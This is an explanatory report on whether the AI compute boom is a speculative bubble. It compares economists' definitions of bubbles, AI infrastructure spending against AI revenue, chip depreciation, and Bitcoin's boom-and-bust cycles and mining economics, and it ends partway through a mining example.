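# Is the AI Compute Boom a Bubble? The Comparison with Cryptocurrency and Whether Bubbles Can Be Identified in Advance

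## What is a speculative bubble, and what would make the AI compute boom one?

In everyday use, a speculative bubble is a steep rise in an asset's price that the asset's earnings cannot justify, followed by a steep fall. The usual examples include the Dutch tulip mania of 1636–37, the Mississippi and South Sea bubbles of 1719–20, the English railway mania of the 1840s, the internet-share boom that ended in 2000 and the housing boom that ended in 2007. The word entered finance in 1719, when Daniel Defoe, Jonathan Swift and others used it for new companies they thought empty and deceptive, according to *The Bubble Triangle*, the opening chapter of William Quinn and John Turner's *Boom and Bust*.

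Since 2023, companies have spent very large sums on AI compute (the chips, servers and data centers that train and run AI models). The shares of the firms involved rose steeply and then fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, and many commentators call the boom a bubble. In mid-October, *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?* (Ma, 2026) described Wall Street as still debating whether the latest warnings were real or another false alarm. The dispute is partly about facts, but a good deal of it is about what "bubble" means.

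### Competing definitions

The strictest definition comes from Eugene Fama, the University of Chicago economist best known for arguing that share prices reflect the available information. His Nobel lecture, *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing* (Fama, 2013), defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". *Fama on bubbles* (Engsted, 2014) points out that he based this definition on how policymakers seemed to use the term. Under it, a price that doubles and then halves is a bubble only if somebody could have known beforehand that it would halve.

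Charles Kindleberger, an economic historian at MIT, looked instead at who is buying and why. *Bubbles in History* (Kindleberger, 2018) defines a bubble as a sharp price rise in which early gains make people expect more, attracting new buyers. Most of these are speculators, who are more interested in trading profits than in the asset's use or earnings. A steep fall usually follows. Kindleberger reserved "boom" for a longer, gentler rise, which may subside without a crisis.

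Early railway shares attracted three groups of buyers in turn, Kindleberger wrote. The first did business along the route and wanted the line to help their other businesses. The second wanted a share of the railway's profits. The third were speculators who borrowed, or paid only the first instalments, and meant to resell before they had to pay the rest. So a bubble of this kind can start from a sound investment. Kindleberger's earlier book, *Manias, Panics, and Crashes* (1978), describes new opportunities for profit that people seize "and overdo", often with borrowed money, until they notice the excess and rush back to cash.

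Robert Shiller, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize with Fama, defined bubbles mainly by their psychology. In his definition, which *Speculative Asset Prices* (Shiller, 2014) repeats from an earlier book, news of rising prices stirs up enthusiasm, the enthusiasm spreads from person to person, and the stories that might justify the prices grow as they spread. People who doubt the asset's real value buy anyway, partly out of envy and partly from "a gambler's excitement". Shiller thought such investors move together from one superficially plausible theory of value to another, but he did not think they are crazy. He also thought a bubble can reinflate after it bursts, as the booms that ended in 1929, 2000 and 2007 all did within a few years.

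Cochrane (2013), a finance economist, objected that this is an explanation and not a definition, because a definition should identify a pattern in the data that anyone can check. The objection has force, since nobody can see envy in a price chart. Quinn and Turner avoid the problem by borrowing another of Kindleberger's phrases and defining a bubble as a price rise over an extended range that "then implodes". Their definition leaves out motives and any judgment of what the asset was really worth, which they think only leads to long arguments about whether an episode was a "real" bubble. They accept that, under this definition, nobody can be fully certain of a bubble until it is over.

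A question about the future needs a definition between these positions. The most useful working definition of a bubble is a large price rise that the asset's future cash flows cannot justify and that is followed, or probably will be followed, by a large fall.

### Why Fama doubts that bubbles exist

Fama accepts that prices sometimes collapse, but he argues that if bubbles in his sense were common, forecasters should sometimes be able to reliably predict losses for shareholders. With Kenneth French, he tried to forecast the American market's returns from dividend yields. The forecasts sometimes fell below zero, but never by more than two standard errors, roughly the usual threshold for telling a signal from chance. With William Schwert, he tried short-term interest rates and again found no reliable forecasts of a loss. He added that the favorite examples of bubbles were associated with rather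 good market forecasts of real economic activity, and he concluded that "bubble" is a "treacherous" term.

He also argued in a public radio story, WABE's *What's A Bubble?*, that if prices were plainly too high, investors would stop buying and the bubble would never get far. That depends on doubters being able to act. Quinn and Turner note that betting on a fall usually means short selling, which is borrowing a share, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less, and that the possible loss is unlimited if the price keeps rising. Some professionals instead buy shares they know are overpriced, planning to sell before the price falls.

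Fama also complains that after each crash, the press uses hindsight to find somebody who predicted it and ignores everybody whose predictions failed. He said he would believe that Shiller could spot bubbles if Shiller correctly identified the next ten. Shiller replied that he probably could, if he lived long enough.

To show that a price is too high, one needs a model of the right price, so any test of the market is also a test of the model. If the market price differs from the model's price, the model may be wrong. Economists call this the joint hypothesis problem.

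Shiller replies that Fama's tests are too weak to settle the matter. If fads push prices too high and the excess disappears over many years, day-to-day price changes will still look almost random. Fama's 1964 dissertation found an average correlation of only 0.03 between one day's price change and the next for thirty large American companies, but a market full of fads could produce a similar figure. More frequent data would not help, because the strength of the tests depends on how many years the data cover. Engsted adds that theorists have described "rational bubbles", in which investors knowingly hold overpriced assets in the hope of reselling them, and these need not make a fall predictable.

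In 2016 Fama restated his demand about bubbles: "I want a systematic way of identifying them." In response, *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) examined what happened after steep rises in the share prices of whole industries. It found that Fama was mostly right that such rises do not predict low returns on average, but wrong that nothing about the aftermath is predictable.

### What an asset is worth

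All of these arguments, except the versions that look only at the shape of the price, depend on fundamental value, which is what an asset is worth given the cash it will pay its owner in future. Future cash is worth less than cash today. If investors require a return of r a year, a dollar that arrives next year is worth 1/(1 + r) dollars now, a dollar that arrives in two years is worth 1/(1 + r)², and so on. In the simplest version of the theory, as Shiller writes it, fundamental value is the sum of all expected future dividends, each discounted in this way.

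Suppose that a share will pay D next year and that the payment then grows at a steady rate g for ever. The sum is

P = D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + D(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + …

Each term equals the one before it multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + r). As long as g is smaller than r the terms shrink, and the whole series adds up to

P = D / (r − g)

Take D = 1 dollar and r = 8 percent:

| Expected growth, g | r − g | Fundamental value, P |
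|---|---|---|
| 4 percent | 4 percent | 25 |
| 5 percent | 3 percent | 33 |
| 6 percent | 2 percent | 50 |

Two investors can agree on next year's payment and the return they require, but if they disagree by two percentage points on how fast payments will grow, one can arrive at twice the other's price without either being irrational. So a price of 50 for a share that pays 1 is, by itself, little evidence of a bubble.

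A fall in price is also weaker evidence of a bubble than it seems. If the required return r is 8 percent and investors lower their growth forecast from 6 to 4 percent, the fair price drops from 50 to 25, although the company has not shrunk and its payments are still growing. If the growth forecast stays at 6 percent but r rises from 8 to 9 percent, the fair price drops from 50 to 33.

No company grows at a fixed rate forever, and a chip maker in a boom may grow far faster than any r for a few years. Analysts therefore forecast cash year by year for the early years and use a formula like this one only for the years after that, but the valuation is still uncertain. In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, Wang and Chen (2026) measure the gap between an AI share's market price and its modelled value, and they warn that a large gap may only mean the model has missed something. They give more weight to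 a gap that persists and widens while prices accelerate, sentiment is extreme and revenue stays weak.

Outside evidence can sometimes help check g. DeLong (2025), in *Yes: AI Is a Bubble*, argued that long-term interest rates should be high if a productivity boom were coming, but that they were low by historical standards when he wrote. He took this as a sign that optimism about shares was unwarranted. The evidence is suggestive at best, because low interest rates also reduce r, which raises the fair price.

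### From chip maker to AI user

Applying this to AI requires specifying which company's price is meant, because a long chain of companies connects chip factories to the people who use AI. Nvidia and Broadcom design the main AI chips, including GPUs, which are processors first developed for graphics. The Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures the chips, the Dutch firm ASML supplies critical equipment for making them, and Micron supplies fast memory. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (2026) treats these firms as the physical bottlenecks of the boom. The largest buyers are the hyperscalers, cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. Smaller "neoclouds" such as CoreWeave also buy chips, often with borrowed money, mainly to rent them out. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, and businesses and consumers pay the developers through subscriptions or based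 on usage.

An interviewee in the Harvard Gazette's *Should U.S. be worried about AI bubble?* (2025) said that adding one and one takes a calculator a single calculation, while asking a generative AI system may take a trillion. Somebody has to buy the chips for that capacity before users' money comes in, hoping for profits later. A chip maker can therefore earn large profits today while the profits of its customers' customers are still a forecast.

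The motives Kindleberger asks about also differ along the chain. A speculator can buy Nvidia's shares only to resell them. A cloud company buys Nvidia's chips to use or rent out, and because chips lose value as they age, it cannot be buying them in the hope of reselling them at a profit. If buying the chips is a mistake, the company has misjudged future demand.

### Four claims inside one word

People who call AI a bubble may mean that share prices are too high, that companies are building too much capacity, that the borrowing behind the construction is fragile, or that the technology will disappoint. Any of these claims can be true without the others.

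A chip maker's shares can be overpriced even if the company has no debt and all its chips are busy running AI that works superbly. Suppose the shares sell for 50 because buyers expect 6 percent growth, but a careful forecast supports only 4 percent growth and a price of 25. Something like this happened in the late 1990s. Wang and Chen note that search, online shopping and internet infrastructure did become central to the economy, but many internet companies' shares were still wildly overpriced. In *Nvidia's stunning rise offers flashbacks to Cisco and the dotcom era* (Roberts 2024), the historian of finance William Goetzmann says that shares did not fall back to where they had started after the South Sea crash, because many of the companies were part of a real change in the economy.

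Building too much is a different error, and sensible managers can make it. *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026), a paper from the Takshashila Institution in India, describes a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leads to a bad result for all. Falling behind in AI could finish a large technology company, whereas spending too much only costs it money, so each company spends heavily and the total is too large. The companies' shares need not be overpriced if investors expect the waste and pay less for them. Customers may gain from cheap surplus capacity. Thompson, a journalist who thinks there is an infrastructure bubble, insists that this is not the same as saying that the models don't work.

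The worry about borrowing is that owners may run out of cash before their investment pays off. Suppose a neocloud takes a two-year loan to buy chips that need four years of rent to pay for themselves. Even if customers rent every chip, the company will fail if no lender renews the loan. The economist Hyman Minsky used the term speculative finance for borrowing like this, in which the loan comes due before the project has paid off and the borrower depends on lenders to renew it.

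The amount of borrowing also affects how far the damage from a crash spreads. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Morgan Stanley's analysts estimated the big technology companies' own cash would cover only half of their planned AI spending through 2028. According to Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles*, losses on internet companies in the dot-com years fell mostly on shareholders, while the telecom firms that had borrowed to lay too much fiber went bankrupt. Quinn and Turner find that the damage from a crash spreads most often through banks. Circular financing, in which a supplier invests in or lends to its own customers, adds another weakness because part of the demand then depends on the supplier's money.

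AI could fall well short of its promoters' forecasts and still fill every data center, if the builders had planned for modest demand. Shares could have been fairly priced too. A share with an even chance of being worth 50 or 10 is fairly priced at 30, and buyers who then see it drop to 10 have lost a reasonable bet. Fama accuses people who identify bubbles after the fact of missing much the same distinction between a fair price followed by a bad outcome and a price that was too high.

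This claim also has the least support. Wang and Chen argue that growing revenue, adoption by businesses and measured productivity gains support a good part of AI valuations. They find the bubble-like features in highly valued private developers of AI models, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data center projects. *Understanding the AI Bubble*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes training new models as the riskiest investment, because freely available models keep improving and matching a given level of ability costs less each year. These risks don't depend on the technology failing. Smith (2025), in *The AI bust scenario that no one is talking about*, warns that AI could work, spread very fast and still make no profit. In the formula, D would stay small because users would get the benefit.

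## Can AI revenue justify the spending on chips and data centers?

Overbuilding is easier to check for than overpriced shares, because the companies building data centers publish their spending and revenue. But the largest of them do not report AI separately from the rest of their business, so comparing AI spending with AI revenue involves some guesswork.

### What the builders spend

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spend far more on data centers than anyone else. Their capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings) has grown faster every year since 2023.

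| Year | Capital expenditure of the four, billions of dollars | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 155 | |
| 2024 | 251 | 62 percent |
| 2025 | 416 | 66 percent |
| 2026 (company plans) | 720–740 | 73–78 percent |

Charles Fitzgerald, a blogger who has tallied this spending for a decade, compiled all of these totals. The 2023 figure is from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), and those for 2024 and 2025 are from its *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. The 2026 plans are from his October tally, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which also puts third-quarter spending at more than $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Microsoft cut its plan for the year by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

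None of the four companies has given a figure for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more," Google expects a significant increase, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely. That would put them ahead of a Goldman Sachs model, cited by Wang and Chen, in which AI-related spending grows about 16 percent a year, from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031.

Not all of this money goes to AI. Amazon's total includes warehouses and trucks, and its cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion it spent in the third quarter. Using regulatory filings from the four companies and Oracle, the research group Epoch AI estimates that spending grew 72 percent a year from mid-2023 to the end of 2025, or doubled about every 15 months. The filings do not give the AI share, so Epoch AI attributes the growth to AI based on what the companies told investors.

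The spending has used up most of the companies' spare cash. The four companies' combined free cash flow, which is the cash they generate minus their capital expenditure, was $62 billion over the latest twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. At Amazon, Google and Meta, it was negative in the third quarter.

Much of this spending goes to Nvidia. The company reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending in October 2026, up from $57.0 billion a year earlier. Data centers accounted for $107.6 billion of that revenue, and operating profit was about 67% of the total. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the current quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

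These accounts carry a caveat, because in December Nvidia missed the deadline for its full quarterly report due to weaknesses in its internal financial controls (ABC News, *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report*, 2026). The company said it had found no resulting errors in its published financial statements (Open Magazine, *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Filing as Huang Inquiry Uncovers Financial Control Weaknesses*, 2026).

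### What users pay

The best evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic, which had to disclose its finances before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, up from $11.6 billion the quarter before and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, which suggests that the growth came from heavier use by existing customers as well as from new ones.

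Anthropic still lost $567 million on its operations, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. It attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching charitable donations. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, without the donation charges and share-based pay, the company made an adjusted operating profit of 15 percent of revenue, down from 19 percent. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. The much larger net loss of $23.3 billion was mostly an accounting charge on convertible notes, so it is little evidence of whether selling AI is profitable.

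Anthropic's spending commitments are large compared with its revenue. It has promised about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and $70 billion of that falls due within twelve months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). At the third-quarter rate, a year's revenue would be $68 billion, less than the commitments due even before Anthropic pays its staff. It therefore has to keep growing or draw on the $147 billion it had available in cash, short-term investments and credit. The $895 billion total excludes an estimated $150–175 billion in further payments for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

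OpenAI's position looks weaker. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) relays media reports that the company's annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as at the end of September and almost a fifth short of its fourth-quarter goal. Two months is a short time, and a new product could restart growth. But even a pause hurts a plan that needs fast growth, because computing bills keep rising.

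Cloud companies are selling much more. Microsoft's Azure took in $33.2 billion in the third quarter, up 48 percent (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*), and Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). These figures include ordinary storage and computing as well as AI, and the companies do not publish the split, so growth is a rough stand-in for AI revenue. Azure's quarterly revenue rose by nearly $11 billion in a year, and AI probably accounts for much of that.

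Only money from outside the AI industry can eventually repay the spending on chips, so cloud sales should not be added to AI developers' revenue. Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud alone. If a business pays Anthropic a dollar and Anthropic pays Google 60 cents of it for computing, the two companies together report $1.60 in revenue, but the industry has received only one dollar from outside.

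Some of that money never shows up as AI revenue. Google uses its computing power for search, YouTube, its own models and cloud customers, while Meta, which has no large cloud business, has to recover its spending mostly through advertising. Better ad targeting could pay for a great many chips. But Google's spending may only protect its existing business. Its search revenue grew 12 percent in the third quarter, down from 19 percent in the first, and some investors fear that AI chatbots are taking its users. Spending to keep customers can be worthwhile, but it brings in no new revenue to offset the cost.

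### The 600 billion dollar question

In June 2024 David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, published what became the standard calculation of the gap between AI spending and AI revenue. He started with Nvidia's expected data center sales, at a yearly rate of $150 billion, and doubled that because chips are only about half the cost of running an AI data center. He doubled it again because the businesses that rent the computing power need a profit margin too, which he assumed to be half their revenue. By this calculation, AI had to bring in $600 billion a year to justify the spending. OpenAI, by far the largest seller, was then taking in $3.4 billion a year. Even after adding generous guesses for the big technology companies' AI sales, Cahn found a shortfall of $500 billion.

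Nvidia's data center revenue is now $107.6 billion a quarter, or $430 billion a year. The same arithmetic doubles that twice, which gives a requirement of $1.7 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $118 billion a year. The gap has nearly tripled in dollars since 2024, but it has narrowed as a share of the requirement. The two companies cover about 7 percent, while OpenAI covered less than 1 percent in 2024.

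However, Cahn's formula overstates how much revenue should exist at any one moment. The chips sold in a year earn money over several years, so $1.7 trillion is what one year's purchases must bring in over their whole life. If purchases were the same every year, that would also be the revenue needed each year. But purchases are growing quickly. Suppose each year's chips earn their revenue evenly over five years and purchases grow at Epoch AI's 72 percent a year. The revenue needed now is then

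(1 + 1/1.72 + 1/1.72² + 1/1.72³ + 1/1.72⁴) / 5 ≈ 0.45

of the steady-state figure, or about $770 billion. So a boom can have a wide gap without anyone having misjudged demand. The same reasoning also means that the gap cannot be dismissed as a matter of timing, because revenue has to keep growing for years after the purchases stop growing.

### Working out the break-even

Cahn left out the return that investors want on their money. Suppose a company spends $60 billion on chips and $40 billion on buildings that last 20 years for one project, pays $5 billion a year to run it, and wants a 10 percent return. Each year the project must earn enough to cover the depreciation of the chips and buildings, the running costs and the return.

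| Yearly need, billions of dollars | Chips last 4 years | Chips last 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 60 divided by their life | 15 | 10 |
| Buildings, 40 divided by 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Running costs | 5 | 5 |
| Return, 10 percent of 100 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **32** | **27** |

This is right for the first year and a little harsh afterwards. By the second year the owner has recovered part of the $100 billion and needs a return only on the rest. Lenders handle this with a level payment, the same amount each year, which just repays a sum K over n years at a rate of return r:

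A = K · r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

A is $18.9 billion a year for the chips if they last four years, or $13.8 billion if they last six, and $4.7 billion a year for the buildings. Including running costs, the project needs $28.6 billion a year if the chips last four years and $23.5 billion if they last six. The two extra years of chip life save about $5 billion a year, roughly as much as all the running costs.

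Real figures can replace some of these inputs. Google says that about 65 percent of its infrastructure spending in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years, and the rest to data centers, which last between seven and 40 years. A 10 percent return is reasonable and perhaps modest, since ten-year US government bonds yielded 5.02 percent on December 4 and their holders don't bear the risk that a data center will stand empty. The running costs, 5 percent of the investment a year, are still a guess.

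By this calculation, the four companies' 2026 spending would require about $175 billion of revenue a year if the chips last six years, and $216 billion if they last four. These figures assume spending of $730 billion, the middle of the companies' plans, and buildings that last 20 years. Adding the 2024 and 2025 spending raises the requirement to between $336 billion and $414 billion a year once everything is running. A trillion dollars of spending in 2027 would add another $240–296 billion a year.

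These sums are the revenue that the owners of the computing power need. If AI developers keep half their revenue for research, staff and profit, as Cahn assumed, users would have to pay twice as much, between $670 billion and $830 billion a year. That is close to the $770 billion from his corrected formula, though the match is partly a coincidence because Nvidia also sells to many other buyers. The range is also an upper estimate, because some of the spending serves advertising, search and ordinary cloud customers, and Amazon's share includes warehouses for its retail business.

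Microsoft is a useful test because its cloud revenue is public. Its capital spending was $118 billion in 2025. By the method above, Microsoft needs $28 billion a year to cover that spending if the chips last six years, or $35 billion if they last four. Azure's yearly revenue has grown by about $43 billion, so the growth in sales already seems to cover the capital cost of what Microsoft built last year. The comparison makes Microsoft look somewhat better than it should, because it leaves out the cost of Azure's salespeople and software engineers and of the capacity Microsoft rents from others. Azure's revenue is also insecure if OpenAI, one of its largest customers, cannot pay its bills out of what its own users pay.

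The developers would need to multiply their current $118 billion by six or seven to reach the upper figure. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in the past year, so one more year like that would be enough even if OpenAI's revenue did not grow. But Anthropic's growth slowed to 47 percent in the third quarter, from 144 percent in the second. Four more quarters at 47 percent would take it from $68 billion a year to about $315 billion. Four quarters at 20 percent, which would be exceptionally fast in almost any other industry, would take it to only $141 billion. Current revenue does not justify the spending. Justifying it would take several more years of very fast growth, which nobody can predict from today's accounts.

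Prices also make revenue hard to forecast. If competition halves the price of AI, usage must double to keep revenue level. Meta's managers told investors that their Muse AI is very expensive to run, but they expect to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. That would help Meta's profits if it can keep its prices up. If rivals achieve the same and pass the savings on, usage would have to grow roughly tenfold to keep the same number of chips in use.

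### How long do chips keep their value?

The break-even calculation depends heavily on whether a chip earns money for four years or six, and companies buying similar equipment in the same year have assumed different lifespans. Accountants spread the cost of a chip over its expected useful life, and the yearly charge, called depreciation, reduces reported profit. Google uses six years for servers. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the faster pace of development in AI, while Meta lengthened the life of its own to five and a half years, which cut its expected 2025 depreciation by nearly $3 billion.

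The number of years over which a company depreciates its chips does not affect its cash flow. If it spends $60 billion on chips, it reports a charge of $10 billion a year over six years or $15 billion a year over four, for the same total. But while spending is growing, a longer life keeps reported profits higher, and investors use those profits to value the shares. As Platformonomics puts it, spending first hits cash flow and then "boomerangs back via depreciation to dent earnings".

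In November 2025, Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before 2008, centered his case against AI shares on how cloud companies depreciate their chips. He argued that because Nvidia releases new chips every year or two, these companies should have shortened their depreciation schedules, but they had lengthened them over the years. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because the chips last that long, and that A100 chips, released in 2020, were still heavily used and profitable to run.

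Both can be partly right, because a chip can still work and be worth very little. An owner will keep an old chip running as long as its rent exceeds the cost of electricity, cooling and staff. Suppose a new chip rents for 100 a year and costs 20 a year to run. If newer chips push its rent down by 20 percent a year, it is worth running for about seven years. If the rent falls by 30 percent a year, that drops to four and a half years, and at 40 percent to about three.

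Falling rents reduce returns well before that point. The $13.8 billion annual payment for six-year chips in the example assumes that the chips earn as much in year six as in year one. If their earnings after running costs instead fall by 20 percent a year, they must earn $21.1 billion in the first year to repay the same investment. That is more than the $18.9 billion a year that four-year chips with steady earnings need. Nvidia's evidence that six-year-old chips are still running therefore answers only part of Burry's objection, because returns also depend on how much those chips earn.

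Rental prices give mixed evidence on whether AI revenue can justify the spending. At the height of the shortage in 2023, renting an H100, then Nvidia's leading chip, could cost around $8 an hour. By late 2024 several sellers offered it for about $2, which left a large revenue shortfall for anyone who had planned on the 2023 price. But prices during a shortage are a poor baseline, and there were later signs of strong demand. In late 2025 the cloud provider CoreWeave said that its older A100s were fully booked and that it had re-let a batch of H100s, after a contract ended, at 95 percent of the original price. CoreWeave has an interest in reporting strong demand, however, and a single batch is a small sample.

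The newest evidence favors long useful lives for chips, at least for now. In its November filing, Anthropic said that computing power under short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year deals. In a glut, short-term capacity would normally be cheaper, because owners of idle chips would undercut the long contracts. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply. Older chips hold their value well when customers cannot get enough new ones. But this evidence comes from a shortage that the construction planned for 2027 is meant to end. Anthropic expects to replace its expensive short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as that comes online.

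Limited electricity and lower chip prices could both shorten chips' useful lives even if demand stays strong. If a data center has all the power it can get, an old chip uses power that a new one would turn into far more computing, so the owner may replace it while it still makes money. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joked in March 2025 that once its Blackwell chips were shipping in volume, nobody would take the previous generation even as a gift. Prices also have room to fall. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75 percent, so a chip that sells for $100 costs it about $25 to supply. If competition pushed that margin down to 50 percent, the same chip would sell for about $50. New data centers could then profitably charge much lower rents, and owners who had paid $100 would have to match those rents.

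How busy the chips are matters as much as how long they last. The figures below show the rent needed for each hour of actual use, assuming the example's $60 billion buys 1.5 million chips at $40,000 each (including their share of the servers) and running costs don't depend on how busy the chips are.

| Share of hours in use | Chips last 4 years | Chips last 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | $2.18 | $1.79 |
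| 80 percent | $2.72 | $2.23 |
| 60 percent | $3.63 | $2.98 |

A drop from full use to 60 percent hurts the owner more than losing two years of chip life. Public data on utilization are thin and come mostly from sellers. In November 2025 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that A100s shipped six years earlier were still running at full utilization. That is encouraging, but a fully rented chip is not necessarily doing work that customers will pay for. A developer may reserve chips to train a model that never sells and still pay the owner the same rent.

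Long contracts can protect chip owners from idle chips and falling rents, but they move the risk to customers. If rents halve in 2029, a cloud company with a ten-year contract still collects the old price from Anthropic, which has to charge its users enough to cover it while rivals buy computing power for half as much. The protection depends on the customer's ability to pay, which matters more where suppliers have also financed their customers.

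## How did cryptocurrency booms drive demand for chips, and how did they end?

In 2017 and again in 2021, a large group of customers bought Nvidia's GPUs in bulk to earn cryptocurrency, a kind of digital money that relies on a network of computers, instead of a bank, to keep ownership records. Their income from the chips depended mostly on the price of the coins. Both times, the price fell, their income collapsed within months, and Nvidia's chip sales fell too.

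### Bitcoin's rises and falls

Bitcoin, the first and largest cryptocurrency, began in 2009. In its *Mid-August 2026 Bitcoin ChainCheck* (2026), the asset manager VanEck, which has its own money in Bitcoin, counts four completed cycles of boom and crash. In the 2011 cycle, the first, the price fell from $32 to $2 in five months, but hardly anyone owned Bitcoin then. The later cycles were much larger.

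| Peak | Price | Low | Price | Fall | Old peak regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2013 | $1,150 | January 2015 | $175 | 85 percent | Early 2017, after just over 3 years |
| December 2017 | $19,700 | December 2018 | $3,200 | 84 percent | Late 2020, after about 3 years |
| November 2021 | $69,000 | November 2022 | $15,500 | 78 percent | March 2024, after 2 years and 4 months |
| October 2025 | $126,080 | December 2026, so far | $40,907 | 68 percent | Not yet |

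The latest peak comes from Belov's *Bitcoin's Four-Year Cycle* (2026), and the latest low from EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Falls to $40,906.74, On Course for Worst Week* (2026). Every fall in the table meets the usual threshold for a crash, a drop of at least 40 percent within two years. Economists using statistical tests for bubbles have also found several explosive phases in Bitcoin's price.

Bitcoin's current decline became its longest ever on November 21, when it passed the previous record of 410 days (Daodu, *Bitcoin's 411-Day Decline Is Its Longest Ever*, 2026). A coin cost about $59,700 on December 2. The next day the price fell almost 14 percent after US security agencies urged upgrades to the encryption that protects cryptocurrencies (BNN Bloomberg, *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment*, 2026). Within two days, holders who sold for less than they had paid lost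 about $9 billion, the most on record (Belov, *Bitcoin Realized Losses Hit $5 Billion in a Single Day*, 2026).

People who expect a recovery point out that Bitcoin was 69 to 119 percent higher a year after each of the three earlier lows. But those gains are measured from a day that nobody could identify until later, and a coin that has lost 85 percent must rise more than sixfold to get back to its peak. People who bought at the top have also done worse in recent cycles. The lows of 2015 and 2018 were above the previous cycle's peak, but those of 2022 and 2026 were below it, so somebody who bought at the peak in November 2021 was down 41 percent five years later.

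Bitcoin's survival also makes cryptocurrency as a whole look more resilient than it is. In 2017 hundreds of new projects raised money by selling their own coins, most of which never recovered from the 2018 crash. Luna, a coin worth tens of billions of dollars in early 2022, lost nearly all its value within days that May. Ether, the second-largest coin, recovered from earlier crashes, but International Business Times' *The Bitcoin Crash Is Showing No Signs Of Abating* (2026) put it at its lowest price since the end of 2022.

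### Does Bitcoin have a fundamental value?

Bitcoin pays its owner nothing, so D is zero in the formula P = D/(r − g). By that formula its fundamental value is also zero, and its whole price is a bubble. Fama, who doubts that anyone can reliably spot bubbles in share prices, comes close to this view. In a podcast interview in January 2025, he argued that Bitcoin's price is too unstable for it to survive as money, and that without a use as money it has no value.

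Defenders reply that gold and dollar bills pay nothing either. People hold them because they are useful, and Bitcoin is useful to people who want to send money abroad without a bank or whose government is printing too much money. Its software also caps the supply at 21 million coins. This argument fits the formula if D stands for the yearly value of those services to the owner. But nobody can measure that D, so people can defend almost any price. Those who buy only to resell also get little of the benefit.

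*A Game-Theoretic Foundation for Bitcoin's Price* (2025) bases the price on the network's security and usefulness. A higher price attracts more computing power, which makes the network harder to attack and therefore more useful for holding money. The argument is circular but not necessarily wrong, since ordinary money also has value partly because other people accept it. However, the same loop can also push the price down, and the argument is little help in deciding whether $126,000 or $41,000 was the right price.

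The crash in December 2026 suggests that buyers care about security. International Business Times attributed it largely to news that AI could crack the cryptography that cryptocurrencies rely on. Anyone who could forge an owner's digital signature could spend that owner's coins, and no amount of computing power on the network would prevent it.

### Why miners buy chips when the price rises

Mining is the process by which the Bitcoin network adds new transactions to its records. Miners' computers race to solve a numerical puzzle by making enormous numbers of guesses, and the winner of each round receives newly issued coins plus transaction fees. A miner's chance of winning is its share of the network's total computing power, so its expected daily income is

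income = (h / H) × N × P

where h is the miner's computing power, H is the power of the whole network, N is the number of coins paid out each day and P is the price of a coin.

Bitcoin's software keeps new coins at about 450 a day by making the puzzle harder when more machines join. Adding computing power therefore doesn't raise miners' combined income, which moves with the coin's price. New coins were worth about $57 million a day at the October 2025 peak and $18 million at the December 2026 low.

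Suppose a million identical machines mine a smaller coin that trades at $5,000, and together they earn 1,000 coins a day. Each machine costs $1,000, and each day it earns $5 and uses $2 of electricity.

| | Coin price | Machines | Daily income per machine | After electricity | Days to repay $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $5,000 | 1 million | $5.00 | $3.00 | 333 |
| Price doubles | $10,000 | 1 million | $10.00 | $8.00 | 125 |
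| New machines arrive | $10,000 | 2 million | $5.00 | $3.00 | 333 |
| Price falls back | $5,000 | 2 million | $2.50 | $0.50 | 2,000 |

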